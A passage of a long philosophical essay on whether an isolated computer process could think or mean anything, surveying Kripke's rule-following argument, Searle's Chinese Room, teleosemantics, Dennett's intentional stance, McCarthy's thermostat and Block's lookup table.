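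Raleigh also thinks Wittgenstein was open to the idea that machines could think. Wittgenstein said that we describe only human beings, and things like them, as thinking. He also said that the human body comes as close as possible to being a machine. On Raleigh's reading, the likeness that matters is a regular pattern connecting speech with other behavior, which something inorganic could have but a process with no behavior could not.

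In *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*, which began as a 1988 talk, Nyiri puts more weight on Wittgenstein's advice to look at the word "think" as a tool, since people can change how they use a tool. If computers began doing things that require intelligence in people, and people began to treat them differently, talk of machine thinking might stop being figurative. This is a reasonable account of how usage changes, but it helps less with an isolated process. Nobody interacts with such a process, so we could at most extend to it a way of talking that developed around chess programs with screens.

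### Plus, quus and broken machines

Saul Kripke turned these themes into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines a strange function, *quus*:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Someone works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus, a function that matches addition on every sum she has done before but gives 5 for this one. If so, she should have answered 5 to be faithful to her past meaning. She may remember learning to add by counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can give "count" an equally strange meaning. He accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, and asks only what fact about her makes 125 the answer she *ought* to give.

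An engineer can open an adding machine and find out what it will print for 68 and 57, but Kripke gives two reasons why this doesn't settle which function the machine computes.

Every machine is finite. An adder that works with eight binary digits can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. Given 200 and 100, it produces 44 instead of 300, because it has no room for the remaining 256. It may be adding and making a mistake when the sum exceeds 255, or it may be correctly performing another operation, which starts again from 0 after 255. More memory raises the limit but doesn't remove it, so there will always be a quus-like function that differs from addition only for numbers too big for the machine.

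Machines also break. If a wire melts and the adder prints 5 for 68 and 57, we say that it has malfunctioned. But it is behaving exactly as an object with a melted wire does, and another designer might have wanted the wire to melt at that point. Kripke holds that an event counts as a malfunction only relative to the program the designer intended. Calling it a malfunction therefore depends on what a person meant, which is what the sceptic was asking about.

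The patterns in an eight-bit circuit can stand for the numbers 0 to 255 under one convention and −128 to 127 under another. If the circuit adds the patterns for 100 and 100, the result stands for 200 under the first convention and −56 under the second. The programming language C usually uses longer integers, but the same principle applies. For C's integer types that can't be negative, wrapping round is correct by definition. For types that can, a sum that doesn't fit is an error, and the language standard doesn't define what happens next. The circuit does the same thing in both cases, so whether it has made a mistake depends on a document written by a committee.

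Suppose a stray particle changes one bit in the Goldbach searcher's memory. If the bit belongs to a statement the searcher has derived, checking the statement against the stored rules may show that it doesn't follow. If the bit belongs to the rules, the searcher will apply the altered rules without error. Error-correcting memory could restore the old bit, which gives the process a standard of a sort. But this standard only tests whether the stored contents have changed, not whether they are right, so such memory would also preserve the faulty subtraction in Karazoupis's statement.

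### Dispositions and agreement

The obvious reply to Kripke is that a person means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to answer with the sum. He objects that some numbers are too large for anyone to take in before dying, and that some people are disposed to make mistakes, for instance by forgetting to carry. He also thinks that her dispositions concern only what she *will* say, and not what she should say given what she means.

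Jerry Fodor answered in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that every science idealises. We needn't know everything that would happen to a person with endless memory, as long as we can say that she would give the sum. This works fairly well for an adder. Engineers can see that the same small circuit handles each digit and passes on a carry, and can predict what a longer chain of circuits would do. A machine that computed quus within its capacity would need an extra part to check for 57. Inspecting the machine therefore rules out many strange readings, but it doesn't settle whether losing the last carry is a failure to add or the correct result of a different operation, because the idealisation already treats the memory limit as an interference.

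Kripke finds a solution in Wittgenstein that gives up the search for a fact inside the individual. People are entitled to *say* that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with theirs often enough for them to trust him to add up a bill. If he starts answering 5 to sums like 68 + 57, they correct him, and if correction fails, they stop treating him as someone who adds.

A common objection to the theory that following a rule depends on a community is the case of a woman who has lived alone on an island since infancy. She cuts a notch for every day, realises after a storm that she has missed one, and adds it. She seems to have made and corrected a mistake without anyone's help. Kripke allows that we can say she follows a rule, but adds that we are then taking her into our community and applying our criteria to her. This answers the objection but weakens the theory, since an engineer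 who inspected a sealed program could take the program into the community in the same way.

Wittgenstein's texts can be read as supporting either side on whether a practice needs a community. He imagines people who speak only to themselves as they work, whose language an explorer might learn to translate. He also imagines a caveman who draws regular patterns for his own amusement, and denies that the caveman is following the general expression of a rule. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker concluded that a practice has to be repeated but needn't be shared, while Norman Malcolm thought it did need a community. Baker and Hacker's reading can explain both examples, because the people who talk to themselves do things with their words and the caveman only produces a pattern. The endless chess player is more like the caveman, unless using a stored position to choose a move counts as doing something with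 it.

Communities also make mistakes together. Paul Boghossian pointed out in 1989 that on a dark night everybody might be disposed to call the same cow a horse. A community's dispositions are also finite, since no community has added every pair of numbers. If these are good reasons to reject an individual's dispositions as a standard, they are equally good reasons to reject a community's. Kripke can reply that he was only describing when people make and accept claims about meaning, not defining the right answer as the one most people give. But if no further fact makes it true that Jones means addition by "plus", the lack of such a fact about a machine doesn't set it apart from Jones.

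### Experts, shared objects and reasons

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'", Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, even though his word "elm" referred only to elms. He explained this by a *division of linguistic labour*, in which some members of a community can tell the trees apart and everybody else relies on them. This requires at least one person who can tell them apart, or something in the trees that somebody could test for, so it can't work for a single process with no access to anyone.

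Tyler Burge extended this idea from words to thoughts in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). In his example, a man who has had arthritis for years comes to fear that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the man gives up the belief. Burge then imagines a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in the man's thigh. The man's body and private history are the same, but in that community his fear is true, and Burge argues that it isn't a fear about arthritis.

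The man accepts the correction instead of replying that he was using the word in his own way. This *deference* makes him wrong rather than merely eccentric. Programs can do something similar. Many computers look up local time in a shared database, which its maintainers revise when a government changes its clocks. A disconnected computer will go on using the old table, and after the next change it will be wrong about the time in that country, because it was supposed to follow the current rules. Here the deference belongs at least partly to the programmers who arranged it. (Whether language models defer to the speakers whose words they learned is a harder question.) The endless chess player could contain an instruction to use "bishop" as its makers do, but if they changed the rules, the change would not reach it.

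Donald Davidson gave other people a more basic role. Suppose two creatures see the same tree, and each also notices how the other reacts to it. Lines connecting the creatures and the tree would form a triangle, so he called this arrangement *triangulation*. It helps with the problem of whether CAR-COMING, McDermott's robot symbol, represents a car or a pattern of light at the lens. Two robots in different places receive different patterns of light but have the car in common.

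One robot with two cameras could find the same point, so the geometry doesn't require a second thinker. Davidson thought the second creature was also needed for the idea of error. On his view, having a belief means understanding that it might be false, and we learn this when someone else's reaction differs from ours. He also thought the two must communicate in language. An engineer could easily make a robot less confident whenever another robot disagrees with it, but this alone wouldn't convince Davidson that the robot understood it might be mistaken.

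In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson applied these ideas to Turing's imitation game. The typed exchange may show that the machine's words would make sense as English, but to find out what the machine means by them, the judge would have to watch how it uses them in relation to things that both can perceive. Davidson therefore wanted the judge to be able to see the machine. Putnam objected to his own conversing machine for similar reasons, but Davidson also requires an interpreter. An isolated process gives an interpreter nothing to watch and shares no objects with anyone.

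Robert Brandom explains concepts through shared reasons rather than shared objects. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he denies that a parrot trained to squawk "red" when it sees something red has the concept *red*, because it doesn't take "red" to imply "coloured" or to exclude "green". Someone who makes a claim takes on a *commitment* to what follows from it and may have to show that she is entitled to it. Her listeners keep score of these commitments and entitlements. If she says that the shop is open and later that everyone has gone home, they will treat the two claims as conflicting. Each person keeps a separate score, and no majority settles who is right, so Brandom can allow that a whole community is wrong.

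Software can keep this kind of record. In 1970, Charles Hamblin proposed a "commitment store" for each speaker in a debate, and computer scientists later built dialogue programs around the idea. It is harder to say when a program is committed to a claim and doesn't merely store an entry recording the commitment. In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom treats the prospects of artificial intelligence as depending on whether the ability to give and ask for reasons can be built up from simpler abilities. His account requires other participants, though not a biological body or a childhood. The lone Goldbach searcher derives consequences but has no one to exchange reasons with.

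### Representation before communication

Sloman disagrees with all these views, which put communication near the beginning of thought. He argued in 1985 that "representation is prior to communication" because internal representations came first in evolution, they come first in each individual's learning, and nobody can use a public language without internal processing. A child who couldn't store what she heard could hardly learn a word from her parents.

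Research on animals supports the evolutionary claim. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson reported in 1998 that scrub jays which had stored both worms and peanuts went mainly to the worms after four hours. After five days, if they had learned that worms rot, they went to the peanuts. They apparently kept track of what they had hidden, where and how long ago, without anyone telling them. Desert ants can make navigational errors. If someone picks up an ant that is about to run home and puts it down elsewhere, it runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the old place. It finds no nest there and starts to search. The mistake has consequences for the ant whether or not any community notices it.

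Five-month-olds, who don't yet give or ask for reasons, provide similar evidence. Karen Wynn (1992) showed them a doll on a stage, hid it behind a screen and then added a second doll as they watched. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was one doll than if there were two. Wynn took this as a sign that they expected two, though other psychologists have explained such results by what the babies had grown used to seeing.

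Davidson would have said that *we* call the ant mistaken, but that the ant has no idea of a mistake. That seems true, and it is a reason to deny that ants reflect on their beliefs, but it doesn't show that nothing in them can be wrong. Wittgenstein's position is less strict. He accepted that a dog can believe its master is at the door, but doubted that it can believe he will come the day after tomorrow. Perhaps only more elaborate thoughts need a community.

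If so, animals are only limited evidence that an isolated process can think. Jays and ants show that a creature can represent its surroundings without belonging to a practice, but they have eyes, needs and places to go. The process has none of these, and its proposed subjects are chess and the theory of primes, which no animal or infant seems to think about.

Sloman's better argument for the process is that ordinary computers use numerals to count their own operations, step through memory and pick out items in a list. If a sealed program stops adding to a list because it has reached 500 entries, it has used "500" to count things. This resembles the grocer's use in a limited way, and it may be enough to meet even the strict reading of Wittgenstein's demand.

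### Programs that correct one another

A sealed computer can run several processes. Suppose one program proposes chess moves, another rejects illegal ones, and a third resolves conflicts between them. They share a stored position, so they also have an object to triangulate on. If a practice requires only regular agreement and correction, this arrangement looks like a practice.

If the three programs are copies, their agreement shows very little. Wittgenstein compared a similar kind of checking to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its contents are true. Comparing copies can reveal a stray fault in one of them, which is why engineers put several computers running the same software on the space shuttle. Because this comparison can't reveal a mistake in the shared software, the shuttle also carried a computer with separately written software.

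Programs written by different people make a better community, though not always a much better one. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 programs written independently from the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases considerably more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Knight and Leveson could identify the shared failures because they had another program to compare the results with and a specification of what the programs were for. If they had only compared the 27 programs with each other, a mistake made by most of them would have looked like the correct answer.

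It can be hard to say which programs are wrong. Thousands of computers maintain the Bitcoin payment record, and each rejects any entry that breaks the rules. In March 2013, computers running the newest software accepted a large block of payments that many older ones rejected. The older software used a database with a limit that nobody had meant as a rule, so by the developers' intentions the new software was right. But the developers thought it safer to keep the older computers in the system and persuaded major operators to return to the previous version, so for a while the accidental limit was in practice one of the rules.

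The programs had always strictly corrected one another, but what counted as an error had to be decided by people, who knew what the record was for and who would lose money. More sophisticated programs might be able to discuss this among themselves if they had some purpose to appeal to. Without one, the two groups of computers could have gone on keeping separate records, and nothing in either group would have shown which had broken the rules.

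## What would make the meaning the machine's own

When the Bitcoin record split in 2013, the computers enforced the rules, but only people knew what the rules were for. One might suspect that every program is similar, and that its symbols mean something to its users but nothing to the program itself. Philosophers call such meaning *derived*. A shopping list, for example, is about milk because somebody wants to buy milk. Philosophers call the meaning of a person's thought about milk *original*, because the thought seems to be about milk whether or not anybody reads or uses it.

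Isolation doesn't remove derived meaning, which is the meaning symbols get from the people who use them. A shopping list that slips behind the fridge is still about milk, and a proof-search program that a mathematician wrote and then isolated may still be about numbers in the same way. But nobody supposes that the list is thinking about milk. For an isolated process to think about anything, its symbols need some meaning of their own.

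### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that no program could supply such meaning. He had in mind a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story about a man who stormed out of a restaurant because his hamburger was burned, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although this wasn't in the story.

Searle knows no Chinese. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English, which identifies the Chinese symbols only by their shapes and tells him which ones to pass out when others come in. The people outside call what they send in "questions" and what he sends back "answers". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. The argument is roughly this:

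1. A program operates on symbols only through their form.
2. A person could carry out all of a program's operations without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. If the person who carries out the program gains no understanding from doing so, nothing else understands anything merely because the program is running.
4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle accepts that some machines can think, since he regards brains as machines. He thinks a brain understands because of its chemistry and physics, and he allows that Martians made of different stuff might understand too.

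The *systems reply* rejects premise 3. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, his notes and the stored symbols, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols mean.

This answer assumes that the man would understand whatever any system inside him understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports Jack Copeland's objection that parts of our brains solve equations to help us catch cricket balls, though most of us couldn't solve those equations ourselves. Others argue that the running program might create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the system. If somebody outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?", the reply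 needn't give the man's height, and nothing else about him shapes the answers. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany the man's work without affecting his consciousness.

Supporters of the *robot reply* accept that the room doesn't understand, and propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this, so to him they are only more squiggles. This fairly describes what *he* would know, but to conclude that the robot doesn't understand, he again has to assume that it understands nothing he doesn't.

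Suppose that no paper enters or leaves the room, and that the rule book is a chess program. Alan Turing wrote such a program for a person to follow by hand, and the person needn't know that the symbols have to do with chess, so premise 2 still holds. Premise 3 is the hardest to defend. It is easy to believe that the Chinese room as a whole understands nothing, because we can name something it lacks, namely any contact with a hamburger. But a room that plays chess against itself may have everything it needs to think about chess, if the rules of chess are enough. The only reason left to deny that the whole room is thinking about chess is then that the man in it isn't. That is a bad reason, just as the fact that none of a woman's brain cells understands English is a bad reason to deny that she does.

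But isolation also weakens the systems reply. As Searle points out, people credited the room with understanding only because it gave good answers, and the isolated room gives none. Anyone who thinks its symbols have their own meaning still has to explain where that meaning comes from.

Searle's appeal to the brain's "causal powers" doesn't help much. Rapaport (1985), in *Machine Understanding and Data Abstraction in Searle's Chinese Room*, complains that Searle never specifies what these powers are. Rapaport compares understanding to a *stack*, a store from which one can take only the item added last. Programmers can build stacks from quite different data structures, and all of them are stacks. Likewise, a recording of music is music. Searle instead compares mental states to lactation, which a computer can simulate without producing milk. Both comparisons assume an answer to the question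 they are supposed to settle, which is whether simulated understanding is understanding.

### What a state is supposed to indicate

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan looked for original meaning in a state's history rather than in its chemistry. Dretske starts with natural signs, such as a ringing doorbell. If the wiring is sound, the ringing indicates that someone is pressing the button, but if a short circuit causes it, it doesn't indicate a visitor. Natural signs are therefore never wrong, and Dretske thought this disqualified them as thoughts. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, quotes his view that a system has "something approximating meaning" only if it can get things wrong.

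When a doorbell rings and nobody is there, we call it a false alarm because the bell is *supposed* to indicate a visitor. People gave it that job, so its meaning is derived. Dretske's account of original meaning requires jobs that nobody assigned.

Natural selection provides some. A heart both pumps and thumps, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and had offspring. Millikan calls an effect like this, which explains why things of a certain kind keep getting reproduced, the thing's *proper function*. The processes that produce such functions also include learning and the handing down of customs, as Bar-On explains in *Summary Notes* on Millikan's book *Beyond Concepts* (2017). (The training of a language model may be another.)

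Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, discusses a frog that snaps at a lead pellet and swallows it. The frog's eye sends its brain a signal when something small and dark moves past, and the signal has set off the snap. Whether the signal was wrong depends on what it represents:

| What the signal might represent | Was it wrong about the pellet? |
|---|---|
| Something small, dark and moving | No |
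| A fly | Yes |
| Something to eat | Yes |
| Anything that sets the signal off | No, and it never could be |

Millikan asks what the mechanisms that use the signal need in order to do their job. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was something to eat, so on this approach the signal represents food, and it misrepresented the pellet. Even if the frog had snapped at nothing but pellets all its life, the signal would have been wrong every time.

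This improves on theories that look only at a system's structure. The frog's nervous system would work the same way on any of the four readings, but its history gives a reason to prefer some of them. That history also supplies a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on an interpreter or a community.

The standard isn't exact, though, since "fly" and "food" both fit the history fairly well. Dretske worried about reading too much into such signals, but one can also read too little into them. Many animals, from fish to humans, have circuits that respond to patterns symmetrical about a vertical axis. Valentino Braitenberg pointed out that almost nothing in nature looks like this except another animal facing you. Dennett suggests that the circuit therefore signals, roughly, "someone is looking at you", and that a fish startled by a symmetrical pebble has had a false alarm. He thinks there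 is no precise answer to whether the circuit detects only predators or also rivals and mates.

### Whether computers add

In "Machines and the Mental" (1985), Dretske argued that ordinary computers don't really add. To add is to work with numbers, and a computer handles patterns of voltage, which stand for numbers only because people use them that way. As with Fodor's pocket calculator, what the patterns mean makes no difference to what the computer does, so when we say that it adds, we are describing what *we* do with it. In a passage Dennett quotes, Dretske says that computers have "no access, so to speak, to the meaning of these symbols". In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he similarly holds that symbols carry numerical information only if they have some relevance for whatever is manipulating them.

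But the same argument seems to apply to people. A brain cell responds to chemicals and voltages, and it would respond in the same way whatever they meant. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske illustrated this problem with a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if they had meant something else. If thoughts are like that, their meaning never helps to explain what anyone does.

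His answer was that learning can make what a brain state means part of the explanation of behavior. Suppose a young jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and gets sick. The sight of the orange and black wings had produced a certain state in its brain, and from then on that state makes the jay turn away. An engineer could explain how the state now does this, but to explain why the jay's brain came to be wired this way, one has to mention that the state indicated a poisonous butterfly. What the state indicated therefore helps explain the jay's behavior. If the jay later refuses a harmless butterfly with the same colors, it makes a mistake.

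In an ordinary thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. An engineer knew that the strip's bending indicates the temperature and connected it to the circuit for that reason. The thermostat learned nothing, so on Dretske's account the meaning belongs to the engineer.

Fodor raised two objections to Dretske's account, which Dennett thinks are fatal. The account requires a learning period, when mistakes are impossible because the state is still acquiring its meaning, and a later period when they are possible. In one of them, Fodor asked whether anything marks the end of the learning period. This objection isn't very damaging, since a state could acquire a definite meaning gradually, just as childhood ends without a definite moment when it is over.

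Fodor also objected that Dretske's account gives no meaning to anything innate. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest before it has had a chance to learn anything. Dretske accepted this and denied that there are innate beliefs. Millikan doesn't have to, because on her account the history of the species can give a state its meaning. Dretske can reply that the chick has no idea why it is pushing, but his theory also seems to imply that the chick doesn't represent the egg, which is harder to believe.

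An isolated process could meet Dretske's condition in one limited way. Suppose the Goldbach searcher tries shortcuts and keeps those that save time. It might keep a routine that skips a lengthy sort whenever a certain bit is on, because that bit has usually indicated that a list was already in order. The bit would then have a function that no programmer foresaw, and it would be wrong if it came on when the list was out of order. Somebody may have written the instruction to save time, but evolution also gave the jay its dislike of being sick. However, the bit is only about a list inside the program, and this kind of learning can't give the process a thought about anything outside it.

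### Swampman and the copied program

If meaning depends on history, a thing without a history has no thoughts. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This *Swampman* walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write articles on philosophy. Davidson denied that it recognises the friends, since it has never met them, and he didn't see how it could mean anything by its words or have any thoughts.

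Millikan had already accepted a similar result in 1984. Many people find it absurd, because Swampman would behave sensibly. In a game of chess, he would notice that his bishop was in danger and move it.

The result is less absurd for some thoughts than for others. Swampman can't remember Davidson's wedding, because he wasn't there, and he plausibly can't yet think about Davidson's sister in particular. It is much harder to deny that he is thinking about the bishop in front of him, or about how a bishop may move. Davidson's example is therefore better evidence that thoughts about particular absent things depend on history than that all thoughts do.

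In a letter that Dennett quotes, Dretske said that we could create an artifact that *acquired* original meaning, but not one that had it at the moment of creation. Swampman would presumably start acquiring it soon after he was created, as he dealt with his surroundings. A chess routine that random copying errors had assembled in a sealed computer would not acquire it, however long it ran, unless it learned from its own games.

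Unlike Swampman, a program copied bit for bit has its pattern because the original had it, and people usually copy a program because it works. Copying is therefore a form of reproduction, and on Millikan's account functions can pass from the original to the copy. Copies are harder for Dretske to accommodate, because he tied beliefs to behavior that a creature acquires during its own life. If this excluded copies, a spam filter that had learned to recognize junk mail would stop representing it whenever its owner restored the phone from a backup. Dretske would do better to say that the learner is the program and not the phone.

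However, people sometimes copy a program for reasons unrelated to what its states represent. Suppose an engineer tests a new disk by filling it with whatever files are at hand, including a trained chess program. It seems odd to conclude that this copy means less than one made by somebody who wanted to play chess. One could answer that the reason for the original's structure still explains the copy's structure, whatever the engineer had in mind, and this is probably the best version of the view.

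In the remaining case, one file results from years of learning and another, identical in every bit, from an accident. On any purely historical account, only the first represents anything. This is no more contradictory than the earlier case of two identical programs, only one of which had ever had a camera pointed at the kettle. But both files will produce the same moves for the same internal reasons, so representation in this historical sense can't be what enables a program to choose a move.

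### Dennett's coin detector

Dennett thinks this search for original meaning is a mistake. His *intentional stance* is the policy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as an agent that has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. He holds that a system we can reliably predict this way has beliefs in the only sense there is.

Dennett's example is the coin tester in an American drinks machine, which he calls a *two-bitser* because "two bits" is slang for a quarter, the 25-cent coin. When it accepts a coin, it enters a state, Q, which we can read as "this is a quarter". Sometimes a worthless metal disc puts it in state Q, and we say that it has made a mistake. He holds that it counts as a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters-or-discs, only because of the purposes of its makers and users.

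Dennett then imagines shipping the device to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas, minted between 1966 and 1984 from the same metal blanks as American quarters, look different but are indistinguishable to the machine. If the local drinks company chose the device because it accepts them, then state Q now means "this is a quarter-balboa", and an American quarter counts as a fake. If the device arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing. In both cases the inside of the device is unchanged. Dennett adds a counter that stands at 1,435,792 after ten years of American coins, and asks whether this "memory" of them would make a difference. He doesn't think there is any deeper fact about what the state means.

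Most philosophers would agree, because the two-bitser is only a device, but Dennett says the same about people. Suppose Jones is taken without his knowledge to a planet where the animals that look like horses are "schmorses". He sees one and has a thought about what it is. Fodor, Searle and Dretske believe there is a fact about whether he wrongly thinks it is a horse or rightly thinks it is a schmorse, even if nobody can discover which. Dennett believes there is no such fact when two interpretations are equally well supported.

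To support this, he imagines someone who wants to hibernate until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, and perhaps make alliances with other robots. It will form its own plans, some of which may go against its owner's interests. If the robot's meaning is still only derived, because somebody designed it for a purpose, then so is ours, because evolution designed us to protect our genes.

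Dennett's comparison shows that having a designer doesn't prevent a thing from having thoughts, but it gives less support to the claim that human meaning is derived. A shopping list gets its meaning from somebody who already has thoughts about milk. Natural selection has no thoughts, as Dennett insists, so whatever we got from it can't be borrowed in that sense. Millikan and Dretske could say that original meaning is just meaning acquired this way. Dennett could reply that it will still be indefinite in places, as the frog's signal is, and he seems to be right.

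In Dennett's view, an isolated chess program differs from a person only in degree. An engineer who traced its activity could often predict the next position by asking what a good player would do, which is much quicker than following every instruction. But Dennett designed this method, the intentional stance, for predicting behavior, and the isolated program's only behavior is internal, so the engineer would first have to decide which changes in the machine count as moves.

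### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy doubted that there was any real problem about reference, and he was equally relaxed about ascribing beliefs to machines. His *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) calls it *legitimate* to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. Even someone with a program's full listing may not know what state the program is in, and may find it easiest to describe what she does know in terms of beliefs.

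He applies this, partly as a provocation, to a simple thermostat. He ascribes to it one goal, that the room should be OK, and at most three beliefs, that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. It has no other beliefs, not even about whether the heating is on.

McCarthy doesn't let us ascribe whatever we like. He prefers a set of beliefs that meets these conditions:

- It includes some of the more obvious consequences of its members.
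- It is fairly consistent.
- It changes in reasonable ways, through inference, observation or communication, and not too fast.
- It makes the machine's behavior a sensible way to pursue its goals.
- It includes what the machine asserts, unless there is reason to think the machine is lying.
- It is no larger than it needs to be.

The last condition keeps us from ascribing beliefs to stones. It also counts against ascribing them to the process that shuffles a list forever, since calling its states beliefs would explain nothing about them. The Goldbach searcher is a much better candidate, because it adds consequences of what it already has and may reject contradictions. But the conditions about observation and speech, which tie beliefs to a subject, don't apply to it, and the remaining conditions don't show whether its beliefs are about numbers. McCarthy expected that very different sets of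 beliefs would rarely fit equally well "for systems of practical interest", but a sealed process isn't such a system.

He also considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He would still say it knows whether the room is too cold, because describing it that way could help someone repair it. That is reasonable, but the thermostat still senses the room's temperature. If someone also sealed it in an insulated box, its state would depend only on the temperature inside the box, and a repairer would be more likely to say it was wrong about the room than that it knew whether the room was too cold.

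Searle thought that McCarthy had refuted himself. The study of the mind, he wrote, begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this must be false. He admits that he offers no argument for this starting point. He also asked whether a piece of metal on the wall could have nervous, dogmatic or superstitious beliefs. McCarthy has an answer to that, since he ascribes mental qualities one at a time and says that most machines have very few of them.

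### A table of answers

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) raises a harder objection to both McCarthy and Dennett. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block held that it has no more intelligence than a toaster.

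The intentional stance would work perfectly on this machine. If the judge typed that her dog had died, it would be useful to assume the machine now believed this and wanted to be kind. McCarthy can't easily exclude the machine either. He rejects definitions of belief in terms of behavior, because a polite man may believe you are stupid and never show it. But he also says a machine needn't represent the sentences it believes. We could therefore match each point in a stored conversation with a suitable set of beliefs, and these would be consistent and change in sensible ways.

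Such a table couldn't exist. If the judge had only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, ten turns would require about 10³⁰ replies and thirty turns about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett's supporters can therefore say that any real machine that converses well must work some other way. This is a good defence of the stance as a practical test, but not of the claim that having beliefs is just being predictable in this way.

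Sloman's objection that such tables fail on unforeseen questions doesn't apply to Block's table during the first hour, so the table must have some other failing. When a woman learns that her dentist has moved, that one change in belief affects where she drives, what she tells her son and which bus she suggests. In the table, the new address appears on separate lines, which agree only because the author made them agree. If a stray particle altered one line, the others would stay the same, because nothing in the machine affects them all the way the woman's one belief affects what she does and says.

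This supports Sloman's view that we need to know how a machine produces its behavior and what it would have done in other circumstances. This knowledge matters even more for an isolated process, which has no behavior for anyone to watch. Two endless chess players could go through the same games, one working out its moves and the other reading them from a table, but only the first would have any state that was plausibly a thought about a threat to its king.

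### Understanding as a cluster, and what matters to a machine

Sloman doubts that we should expect a yes or no even when we know how a machine works. He argued in 1985 that "understanding" names a cluster of abilities, and that different people, animals and machines have different parts of it. His list includes:

- building complex symbols from simple ones by rules
- connecting symbols with objects and actions
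- drawing inferences
- finding and correcting errors in what one has stored
- extending one's language when it proves inadequate
- using symbols to form goals and to consider possibilities

A filing cabinet has none of these, but even a simple computer has a few. Sloman thinks the ordinary word "understanding" is too imprecise to settle which of them *real* understanding requires. Whether a virus is alive is a similar question, because biologists can say exactly what a virus does without settling it.

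Searle had already rejected this kind of answer. He agreed that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood English well, French less well and German worse. But he thought he clearly understood no Chinese, and that an adding machine clearly understood nothing. Sloman can accept that a cluster has clear non-members. He needs only to deny that every computer is one of them, and his list gives him some reason to do so.

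The list also leads him to a more demanding condition, that information must matter to the machine. An important part of human understanding is that "what we understand matters to us", and merely storing information, drawing conclusions and carrying out instructions leaves this out. He says the machine would need its own desires and dislikes. It would need *motive generators*, parts that create and change its goals, and ways of comparing those goals. If its goals developed through years of experience, it would no longer make sense to say that it had only its programmer's desires. A machine without all this could understand well enough to be an "utterly slavish servant", but one shouldn't trust it to manage a company or look after children.

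Nothing matters to the endless chess player in this sense. It picks the moves with the best scores, but if it loses, it sets up the pieces again. One could design a sealed program with more at stake, such as one with too little memory to keep everything, which might come to protect the records it had found most useful. Sloman's condition doesn't obviously require a connection to the outside world, but everything that mattered to such a program would be inside the computer.

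Critics think this account still describes only the outward form of caring. John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn", and adding a module labelled "motive generator" may not change that. The man in Searle's room could follow rules for creating and comparing goals without wanting to achieve any of them. Sloman could repeat the systems reply, that the man's indifference doesn't show that the system is indifferent. But he would then need to explain how a goal that matters to the system differs from one that only controls what it does next, and his answer is that the goals are arranged in a more complicated way.

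Critics also find consciousness missing. Searle's later writings closely connect understanding with consciousness, and Stevan Harnad, who has defended the Chinese Room, thinks the central problem is feeling. On this view, a sealed program could have every ability on Sloman's list and still understand nothing, because it wouldn't be like anything to be that program. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Searle's original argument doesn't directly support this connection. Someone could hold that a program understands without being conscious, or that a robot has a dog's consciousness and desires without understanding any language.

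Sloman calls the question of whether a machine "really" feels pain mainly an ethical one, which requires a decision about how to treat the machine. He compares it to pointing at a place in the air and asking whether your finger will be in *this* place in five minutes, when the Earth will have moved. The place doesn't exist apart from its relations to other things, and he thinks there is likewise no further entity called "this experience". The comparison is ingenious but not very convincing about pain, because someone deciding whether to leave a sealed program running for a billion years would first want to know whether it was suffering.

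## Chess: when a process is playing and thinking about the game

It is hard to say whether a sealed program could suffer, or whether anything could matter to it. It should be easier to say whether the program could be playing chess, because there is little to chess besides its rules.

### Pieces that exist because of rules

In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle distinguished two kinds of rule. *Regulative* rules, as Placani explains, govern something people could do anyway. People drove cars before there were speed limits, for example. *Constitutive* rules make a new activity possible, and have the form "X counts as Y in context C". In a game of chess, moving the king two squares towards a rook and putting the rook on the king's other side counts as castling. Before there was such a rule, people could have moved two pieces of wood in the same way, but they wouldn't have been castling.

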